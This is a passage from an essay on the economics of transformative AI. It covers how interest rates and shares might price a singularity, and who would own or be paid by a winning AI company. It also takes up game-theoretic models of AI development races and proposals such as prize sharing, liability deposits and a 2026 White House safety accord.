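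Some economists have looked at bonds instead. People who expect to be much richer or to die soon have little reason to save, and those who expect to be richer might prefer to borrow. Less saving and more borrowing push interest rates up. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore argued in an Effective Altruism Forum post in January 2023 that early transformative AI should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation), whether it made everyone rich or killed everyone. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the markets were badly wrong. They developed the argument in an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

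A common textbook formula shows how large the effect could be:

real interest rate = impatience + risk aversion × growth + yearly chance of extinction.

With impatience at 1%, risk aversion at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. If people expected 10% growth instead, the rate would rise to 11%. If they expected 2% growth and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it would rise to 8%. Investors would almost certainly notice changes that large.

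But the formula uses growth in the lender's own consumption. The household in Chen's model expects a singularity to make it poorer, so it has more reason to save. By Chen's equations, a 1% yearly chance of a singularity without extinction lowers the interest rate on a safe one-year loan by about 2.4 percentage points. Low rates could therefore mean either that investors expect no singularity or that they expect one whose gains go to other people.

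Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raised a different objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth might bring more of today's goods or new ones. Someone who expects a treatment that adds 20 healthy years to life might save to pay for it, even if they also expect to be richer.

Competition for wealth could have the opposite effect. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households whose share of the gains from AI depends on how much wealth they hold when it arrives. They would rather own capital than lend, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. In the baseline scenarios, one-year rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Households also accept a lower return on their capital than they otherwise would, because owning it increases their later share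 of the gains.

In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on long-term American government bonds fell around the releases of leading AI models. Together, the releases in 2023 and 2024 seemed to have lowered yields by 1.5 percentage points, from an average of about 4.25%. By Chow and colleagues' reasoning, each release would have made investors expect less growth, or a lower chance of either abundance or extinction. That is strange, since forecasters were bringing forward their predicted dates for human-level AI at the time.

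Nearly all of those models were proprietary. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added many open-weight models, bringing the total to 24 closed releases and 23 open ones. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around a typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around a typical open one. Across all releases, the change was close to zero.

The difference between open and closed models fits the idea that investors care who will profit from AI. A better closed model might make them fear being left behind and save more, while a better open model might make them expect to share in the growth. But Björkegren lists other explanations, such as companies borrowing to build their own systems around open models. The effects of individual releases are also hard to separate, because Björkegren followed each one for 31 trading days and about two of these periods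 overlapped on a typical day. The statistical method allows for the overlap, but it can't rule out that something else moved the bond market on the same dates.

Investors can't get a usable probability of a singularity from any of this. The same low interest rate could reassure one person and worry another, depending on who they think would benefit from a singularity.

### Would an investor own the winner?

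Chen's household buys AI shares as a group, but a real investor has to choose companies, and not all of them sell shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had raised in June. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). That is at most $16.3 billion, or about $120 for each American household. Many more people could own Anthropic shares through index funds and retirement plans (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*).

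OpenAI is still private. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on December 1 that the company now wanted to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. In September it had aimed for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more.

Ordinary investors can still own a little of OpenAI through its backers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a 'Risk Factor' Ahead of Potential IPO* describes a February 2026 funding round in which Amazon was to invest $50 billion. At that round's price, this would buy about 6% of OpenAI. If OpenAI won a prize worth $50 trillion, Amazon's stake would be worth about $3 trillion, before dilution from later share sales. Amazon's shareholders would gain a great deal, unless OpenAI had won by taking over Amazon's business.

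The winner might also be a company that doesn't exist yet. Chen takes this point from a 2012 paper by the economists Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas, who argued that much of the profit from innovation goes to future firms, whose shares today's investors can't buy.

The best-known companies in a new industry often lose. In *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) gives the examples of Yahoo on the internet and BlackBerry, Motorola and Nokia in smartphones. When Smith told current and former OpenAI employees of his doubts about the company's costs and competition, they replied that none of it mattered because OpenAI would reach AGI first. Smith calls this "Pascal's Wager" rather than a business model, and doubts that Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia invested because they expected a sudden and total victory. If he is right, even an eventual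 winner's share price includes little for the chance of such a victory, which would make the hedge cheaper for anyone who does believe in it.

An investor can buy shares in every company instead of picking one, but this weakens the hedge. Suppose four companies are equally likely to win, the winner's shares rise tenfold and the others become worthless. Someone who puts $100,000 into one company has a 25% chance of $1 million and a 75% chance of nothing. Someone who divides the money equally always ends up with $250,000. Both have the same average return, but only the second investor has anything like insurance. If a fifth, unlisted company is just as likely to win as the other four, the second investor has a 20% chance of losing everything.

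An ordinary index fund spreads the money much more thinly. If the winner makes up 5% of a fund and ruins every other company in it, the winner's shares have to rise 20-fold for the fund to break even. A company worth $2 trillion would have to grow to $40 trillion. This is possible with a $50 trillion prize, but a tax that took half of it would leave the fund's owner with a loss.

The index fund does better in less extreme outcomes. If several AI companies prosper and most other firms survive, an investor in the fund benefits from the growth without having to predict which company will do best. Shares in chip suppliers have a similar advantage, because every developer needs chips, at least until one learns to make its own.

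### Would the winner pay its shareholders?

An investor who did own shares in the winner would have only a legal claim on it. OpenAI warned its investors about this in the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, the subsidiary that took their money. It advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation" and said it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world", as quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*.

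OpenAI also had no obligation to make a profit, and it limited investors' returns. Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, told 80,000 Hours that Microsoft's limit was 100 times its investment. Under such a limit, a $1 billion investment could return at most $100 billion, even if the company came to own most of the economy.

These terms belonged to OpenAI's old structure. The limits ended when the company reorganized in October 2025, and all shareholders then held regular equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In a 2026 document for investors, OpenAI warned of a more ordinary risk, its dependence on Microsoft for much of its money and computing power. A charity still has ultimate control of the company. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), members of a coalition that campaigns about OpenAI's structure, argued in Fortune that investors should pay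 more attention to the charity's control.

Outside shareholders have little power at Anthropic either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's prospectus, explains that the seven founders control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A trust chooses most of the board, and its members are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. If Google's shares are of this kind, Google has a financial claim on Anthropic's success but no say in what Anthropic does with it.

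Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic plans to pay no dividends. This is normal for a growing company, and its shareholders can still sell their shares. But a share has value to a buyer only because the company might pay out one day. A company that had won everything could reinvest its profits forever, and its outside shareholders couldn't outvote the founders to stop it.

A dishonest winner could also issue billions of new shares to its managers, or transfer the superintelligence to another company that they own. Courts normally prevent this. They could still do so if the company dominated its market but did not control the government, because it would need banks, customers and a legal system that protected its own property. Founders and employees would also want their own shares to pay. A company that controlled the government would not need banks, customers or legal protection, so outside shareholders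 would depend on its goodwill.

Even moderate doubt that AI shares will pay out in a singularity removes most of the reason to pay extra for them. Suppose AI shares have a 50% chance of becoming worthless in a singularity, while other shares keep their value. At a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, AI shares would then be worth about 14.4 times dividends under Chen's equations instead of 26.5, barely above the 13.3 for other shares.

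Money might also matter less than it does now, so an investor might not need the hedge in the best outcomes. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, considers a future in which people divide up the stars. If one slightly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everyone alive today could have about 10 solar systems, even if they had never bought a share. Bostrom doesn't rely on this, since people may change once they are that rich, and some want more than their neighbors however much they have.

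AI shares can't pay out if humanity goes extinct. The only way to gain financially from extinction is to borrow money and spend it before the end. The shares therefore protect investors only if AI makes some people very rich and others poorer, the investor owns part of a winning company, and courts still enforce property rights. This combination could easily be more likely than either extinction or one company taking over the world, so the shares may be worth having. They protect much better against losing one's income to AI than against such a takeover.

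### Bostrom's proposal for wider ownership

Bostrom wants to make it more likely that ordinary people own part of the winning company and that the company pays them. He proposes open global investment, in which one or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares.

In one version, a single American company would have three classes of shares. Anyone could buy Class A shares, which would carry one vote each. Class B shares might carry 10 votes and Class C shares 1,000. The company could reserve both for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI, or it could give Class C shares to founders and other key parties. All three classes would give their holders the same kind of claim on profits. A limit of perhaps 20% would stop any one foreign country from buying too much.

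Bostrom thinks the greatest threat to shareholders is that a government seizes the company. An AGI company would be a tempting target because it might earn enormous profits, employ few people and get the blame for mass unemployment. Bostrom suggests laws, treaties and public promises against nationalization and punitive taxes, along with data centers in several countries. Wide ownership would also help, because politicians and wealthy people who held shares would have a reason to defend the company's property.

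Bostrom compares open investment with an American government project using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96. For global share ownership it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Open investment would therefore be more equal, but in both cases most people would own almost nothing. An American without savings would be better off with an equal stake in the national project, while a poor farmer in Malawi would get nothing directly from either.

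Bostrom answers that governments, pension funds and charities could buy shares for people who can't, and that taxes on the companies and their shareholders would pay for public services. Chen's paper suggests that taxes could provide most of this protection. In its extreme example, a singularity makes the economy ten times larger but cuts the household's share to a twentieth, so its consumption halves. A 30% tax on the AI owners, passed on to the household, would raise its consumption to 3.5 times the old level, even if 27% of the revenue went to waste. In the milder singularity used for the table, the same tax with the same waste would turn the 25% loss into a gain of about 5%. A tax also helps people who picked the wrong company or never had money to invest.

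The tax works only if a government can still collect it. Under Bostrom's proposal, governments would promise not to impose punitive taxes. That could leave room for a 30% rate, but investors and governments may disagree about what counts as punitive once a company is earning trillions. The promises also protect the company from the government, while small shareholders of an all-powerful company would need the government to protect them from the company. Bostrom intends the proposal mainly for the period before full superintelligence and thinks governance may have to change fundamentally afterwards.

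Part of Bostrom's proposal is already in place. When he published it in 2025, foreigners could buy shares in Alphabet, Meta and many suppliers of AI chips, and they have since been able to buy shares in Anthropic too. Bostrom is open to extending this approach with either several companies or one. If there were one, investors would not have to guess the winner, because governments would help choose it. Governments might give that company subsidies, restrict its competitors' access to chips and let it buy the rest of the industry.

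## Does everyone's hedging make the danger worse?

A company that builds its own AI as a hedge against a rival's superintelligence can raise the risk for everyone, whereas a homeowner who buys fire insurance doesn't make the neighbors' houses more likely to burn. The company's project is one more competitor that the others have to beat, so they may spend more and test less. Their combined efforts to avoid ruin could then bring superintelligence sooner, with a greater chance that its developer loses control of it and an existential catastrophe follows.

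Researchers have used mathematical models of races to study when it makes sense for a competitor to race despite the danger, and what would change its mind. The models can't show how likely a catastrophe is, because their inputs are assumptions.

### More competitors and less caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of this kind. Each team has a level of ability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

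A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

The table gives the chance of disaster when *µ* is 2, which means the most capable team possible is two points ahead of the weakest. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point.

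| What each team knows | Two teams, full enmity | Five teams, full enmity | Five teams, half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team has less to lose by being careless. If five teams know nothing about anyone's ability, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, and its own carelessness matters only if it wins. Cutting corners still improves its chance of winning by as much as it would with two teams. But when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal, more teams can lower the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a very able team that didn't need to cut corners.

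Armstrong and colleagues recommended that teams merge and build trust. A company that starts its own project as a hedge adds another team instead of merging with an existing one.

They also found that teams' knowledge of each other's abilities can increase the danger. When every team's ability is public and enmity between teams is at its maximum, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team, capped at 1. A leader that knows it is only 0.3 points ahead therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

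This result relies on the assumption that even the smallest lead in the score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, vary how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Public knowledge has two opposing effects. Competitors that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close may cut corners to get ahead. In a highly decisive race, the second effect is stronger, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. In less decisive races, public knowledge is often safer.

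AI companies already know from published test scores roughly how close they are to one another. By this reasoning, the scores do the most harm if executives believe a lead of a few weeks will decide the whole race, and less if they expect customers to keep switching to whichever model is best.

### Why a bigger catastrophe might not deter anyone

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that companies might not slow down even when the danger becomes large. The paper, first circulated in December 2025, considers two rivals, each deciding whether to deploy AGI before the other does.

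Let *V* be the value of a successful system, *a* the probability that it is safely aligned with its owner's intentions, *D* the loss to each rival if it isn't, *I* the cost of deploying it, and *S* the share of the value that goes to the loser. The leader can expect

(1 − *S*) × *a* × *V* − (1 − *a*) × *D* − *I*,

and the follower can expect

*S* × *a* × *V* − (1 − *a*) × *D*.

Both lines contain the same term for the catastrophe, because it strikes the follower as well as the leader. Subtracting the second line from the first removes that term and leaves

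(1 − 2*S*) × *a* × *V* − *I*.

This is the advantage of going first, and *D* isn't in it.

In one example, the prize is $50 trillion, deployment costs $200 billion, the chance of success is 80%, and the loser gets nothing.

| Loss to each rival in a catastrophe | Value of going first | Value of letting the rival go first | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $39.8 trillion | 0 | $39.8 trillion |
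| $300 trillion | −$20.2 trillion | −$60 trillion | $39.8 trillion |
| $600 trillion | −$80.2 trillion | −$120 trillion | $39.8 trillion |

In the last two rows, deploying the system does more harm than good on average, even to the company that deploys it. The company does it anyway because letting its rival deploy is worse. Tan calls this the "suicide region". If the possible loss is $300 trillion, deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is above about $75 trillion, but the rivals start racing once the prize passes $250 billion.

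Nuclear deterrence works differently because waiting can avoid the destruction, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason each side has to wait.

The effect may be even stronger for a company's shareholders, who can't lose more than their shares are worth. If they expect a rival's victory to ruin the company, they would lose no more on their shares in a catastrophe than if the rival won, even though a catastrophe would also do them and everyone else great harm.

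Tan also considers developers that trust themselves more than their rivals. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. By its estimate, going first lowers the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth another $30 trillion if the possible loss is $300 trillion and $60 trillion if it is $600 trillion. So the more dangerous it thinks the technology is, the more reason it has to race. Tan cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as executives who have justified competing on grounds like these, though they can't all be running the safest company.

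### Would the rival really go ahead?

Tan compares going first with letting the rival go first, but it is also possible that neither deploys an unsafe system. Suppose that if one company waits, its rival deploys with probability *q*, and that otherwise nobody gains or loses anything. With a possible loss of $300 trillion, waiting is worth −$60 trillion × *q*, while going first is worth −$20.2 trillion. The company should therefore wait if *q* is below about 34%, or below about 67% if the possible loss doubles.

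The size of the catastrophe therefore matters unless the rival is certain to deploy.

Tan's formulas also compare the leader and the follower at the same date, so waiting doesn't make the system any safer in them, although safety improves with research time elsewhere in the model. If the rival would need another year, and safety research in that year raised the rival's chance of success to 90%, letting it go first would cost $30 trillion when the possible loss is $300 trillion. Going first would still be better, because it would cost $20.2 trillion. But with a possible loss of $600 trillion, waiting would cost $60 trillion and going first $80.2 trillion, so the company should wait.

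The winner-take-all scenario assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. This fits poorly with today's market, in which leads last weeks and customers can change suppliers. If the loser kept a quarter of the prize, the advantage of going first would fall from $39.8 trillion to $19.8 trillion. A company would still race against a rival that was certain to deploy. But with a possible loss of $300 trillion, it should wait if *q* were below about 60%, rather than 34%.

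Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let both sides choose whether to race. Two countries each develop AGI either at a normal pace or at a faster one that neglects safety. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that holds back while the other speeds up has a probability *x* of coming first, and if they go at the same pace each has a 50% chance. If either speeds up, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. Speeding up alone is therefore worthwhile if

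(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* is 50, *B* is 10 and *x* is 20%, the left side is 0.3 × 40 = 12. The table gives one country's expected result for a small danger and a large one.

| This country's choice | Danger (*c*) | If the other holds back | If the other speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | 30 | 13 |
| Speed up | 5 | 37 | 25 |
| Hold back | 20 | 30 | −2 |
| Speed up | 20 | 22 | 10 |

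When the danger is 5, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by speeding up, regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. When the danger is 20, they face a trust dilemma like Katzke and Futerman's, and mutual restraint is stable once both expect it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding existential risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

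In the last column, the other country is already speeding up. Joining it is worth 12 points whether the danger is 5 or 20, because a country faces the danger either way. This fits with Tan's result, since Tan's race takes place entirely in that column. A country that doesn't know what the other will do should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is above 12 ÷ *c*, where *c* is the danger. This threshold is 60% when the danger is 20 and 12% when it is 100.

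Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, but in the current race everyone is already accelerating. Tan is right, but companies can choose again with every new model. Abraham and colleagues also analyze repeated choices, and find that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful development earns good returns in the meantime. Restraint would therefore be hardest to sustain near the end of the race, when it matters most.

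In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed, though he added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (both quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that in a prisoner's dilemma, each side would race even if the other had stopped. If the two men meant what they said, their situation is more hopeful, because each would stop if the others did, but they gave up nothing by saying it in public.

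Fudenberg and Koh also show why companies need to see each other stop. In their model, two firms advance a technology that becomes more dangerous as it improves, and a firm that stops does so for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain level of development, and that level is lower when the danger is greater. In one of their numerical examples, doubling the initial danger lowers it from about 3.5 units of development to 1.7.

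If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may keep going until disaster is certain. Until its rival notices, a firm that stops falls behind while the danger continues. Both firms may also keep going if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. So it generally helps if rivals know who has stopped, although knowing how capable each other's systems are can be dangerous. A company that hides its research to protect its lead would also find it hard to convince a rival that it had stopped.

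### Gan's estimate of how much racing matters

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to quantify the race between companies. Gan models labs going through a takeoff, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of a commercial prize, but fast research leaves less time to learn about safety. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all of the labs.

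| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, but arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that delays arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
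| Common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that is best for the labs as a group. It leaves out the benefits to customers of getting better AI sooner, which would favor a faster pace, and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the labs, which would favor a slower one.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then worked out how strongly the prize would have to depend on speed to make them do so. The 69-month figure follows from these and other assumptions. The calculation does not measure how dangerous real AI is or how real companies respond to the danger.

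The three labs race because they are competing for the prize and because each counts only a third of the danger it creates. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab already counts all of its danger, removing the contest closes only the last 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

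The order matters because the two forces strengthen each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed, including a better chance of winning the prize.

The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is counted first, 20% if it is counted second, and 44% on average. Under the same assumption, the common rule lowers the risk from 25% to about 4%. So it would be wrong to take the 91% as the share of real-world AI risk that competition causes.

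The first three rows of the table matter most for hedging. If a third company joins two others because it is afraid of being left out, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75%. The increase comes entirely from the labs racing harder, since Gan assumes that an extra lab adds no danger if everyone goes at the same speed. The new company's hedge is also worth less than it seems. As one of three equal labs, it has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, but only about a one-in-twelve chance of doing so and escaping catastrophe.

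In another version, each additional lab brings its own danger. Individual labs may then race less as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five labs.

### What if the labs published everything?

In Gan's model, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, even though scientists usually make faster progress when they share results. A lab that published everything could never get ahead of the others, so it would have no reason to race for the prize. Its research would also advance every lab's system at once, so it would count the full danger of going faster instead of a third of it.

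Real openness falls short of this. A lab that publishes after a delay keeps a head start. With Gan's numbers, a four-month lead improves a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 35%. Labs can also publish some findings and keep others private. A lab that releases the weights of a finished system, for example, need not explain how it trained the system or what it is working on next. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

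If a company hoped to win everything, its competitors would also have little reason to believe that it had shared all its findings.

### Sharing the prize

If losing were less terrible, companies would have less reason to race. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Tan adapts the idea into a treaty that gives the loser a share.

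How much sharing the prize slows the race depends on who gets the money. In the earlier example, going first was worth $39.8 trillion more than letting the rival go first. That advantage would fall to $19.8 trillion if the winner had to give half of the prize to the public, and would disappear if it had to give half to its rival. A payment to the rival has a larger effect because it makes losing more attractive as well as making winning less attractive. A windfall clause that benefits all of humanity may be fairer, but it does less to slow the race.

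Sharing with the rival prevents a race by itself only if the shares are nearly equal. In the example, if the rival is certain to deploy, a company races unless the loser's share is at least 49.75%. A smaller share helps only when each side thinks the other might hold back.

Some companies already own part of a competitor, so they would share in its gains if it won. If two rivals each owned a quarter of the other, the loser would get a quarter of the winner's value, provided the winner honored its shareholders' claims. Google's stake in Anthropic gives Google less reason to fear losing to it. But when Google buys new shares, Anthropic can spend the money on computers and develop AI faster. Buying existing shares from another investor gives the company no money directly, so this hedge is safer for everyone else than building or financing a rival system. Competition authorities might object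 if rivals owned large parts of each other, because the rivals would also have less reason to compete on price.

### Making developers pay for the danger

Liability instead makes it more expensive to deploy an unsafe system. Nobody could sue after an extinction, so Tan proposes that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate. The follower doesn't pay this penalty, so the penalty still affects a developer's choice between leading and following, unlike the catastrophe, which harms both leader and follower.

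Tan calculates that the deposit should be twice the loss that a catastrophe would cause each rival. Doubling it makes the developer count both rivals' losses, but not anyone else's. If each rival would lose $300 trillion, the deposit would be $600 trillion. Tan accepts that nobody could pay this and suggests the rule mainly for disasters that people would survive.

The paper is also inconsistent about when the developer loses the deposit. In the description, the developer loses it for any uncertified deployment, but in the equation, only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If the loss were automatic, the deposit could be smaller. With a 20% chance of failure and a possible loss of $500 billion to each rival, it would be $200 billion instead of $1 trillion. A very large AI company might be able to raise that much.

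But a company that expected to win $50 trillion might readily give up $200 billion. Liability therefore deters least in the winner-take-all scenario, where the prize is largest. It could deter more in an ordinary market, where a large deposit might exceed the profit from releasing a model a few months early.

Tan doubts that a smaller disaster would slow the race by itself, since it would only raise estimates of a loss that doesn't affect the decision to race. But if rivals might hold back, such a disaster could make restraint more likely even without new laws. It could also persuade governments to introduce liability or prize sharing.

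### The White House Accord and limits on speed

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

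The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast labs develop AI. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could make the race safer by getting labs to do more safety research. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, even though the labs respond by racing harder. But the accord doesn't require anything close to 25%.

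The audits could also support stronger measures. Tan's deposits require someone to issue trustworthy safety certificates, and an agreement to stop requires someone to confirm that each company has stopped. The accord's outside auditors might eventually do both, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. That would make the audits compulsory but still leave each company free to choose its own speed.

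A company that slowed down alone would reduce the risk much less than a common limit would. In Gan's model, if one of three labs cut its research almost to nothing, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, but it would fall to 6% if all three made the same cut.

A limit that cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power is hard to imagine, since companies would have to abandon nearly all the work their investors are paying for. A limit that delays superintelligence by at most a year is more realistic and would still lower the risk from 75% to 47%. Either limit would need inspections, because a lab that secretly sped up while the others obeyed would have a better chance of winning. Gan also notes that regular meetings between competitors could raise antitrust concerns, though a limit on research differs from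 an agreement on prices.

Foreign competitors are a harder problem. All six companies that signed the accord are American, and the best Chinese models are only a few months behind. A one-year delay that applied only to American companies could erase their lead, although Chinese developers might also slow down if they had fewer American advances to copy. *The IAEA Solution*, a study of technology races, suggests a bargain in which the trailing country agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.
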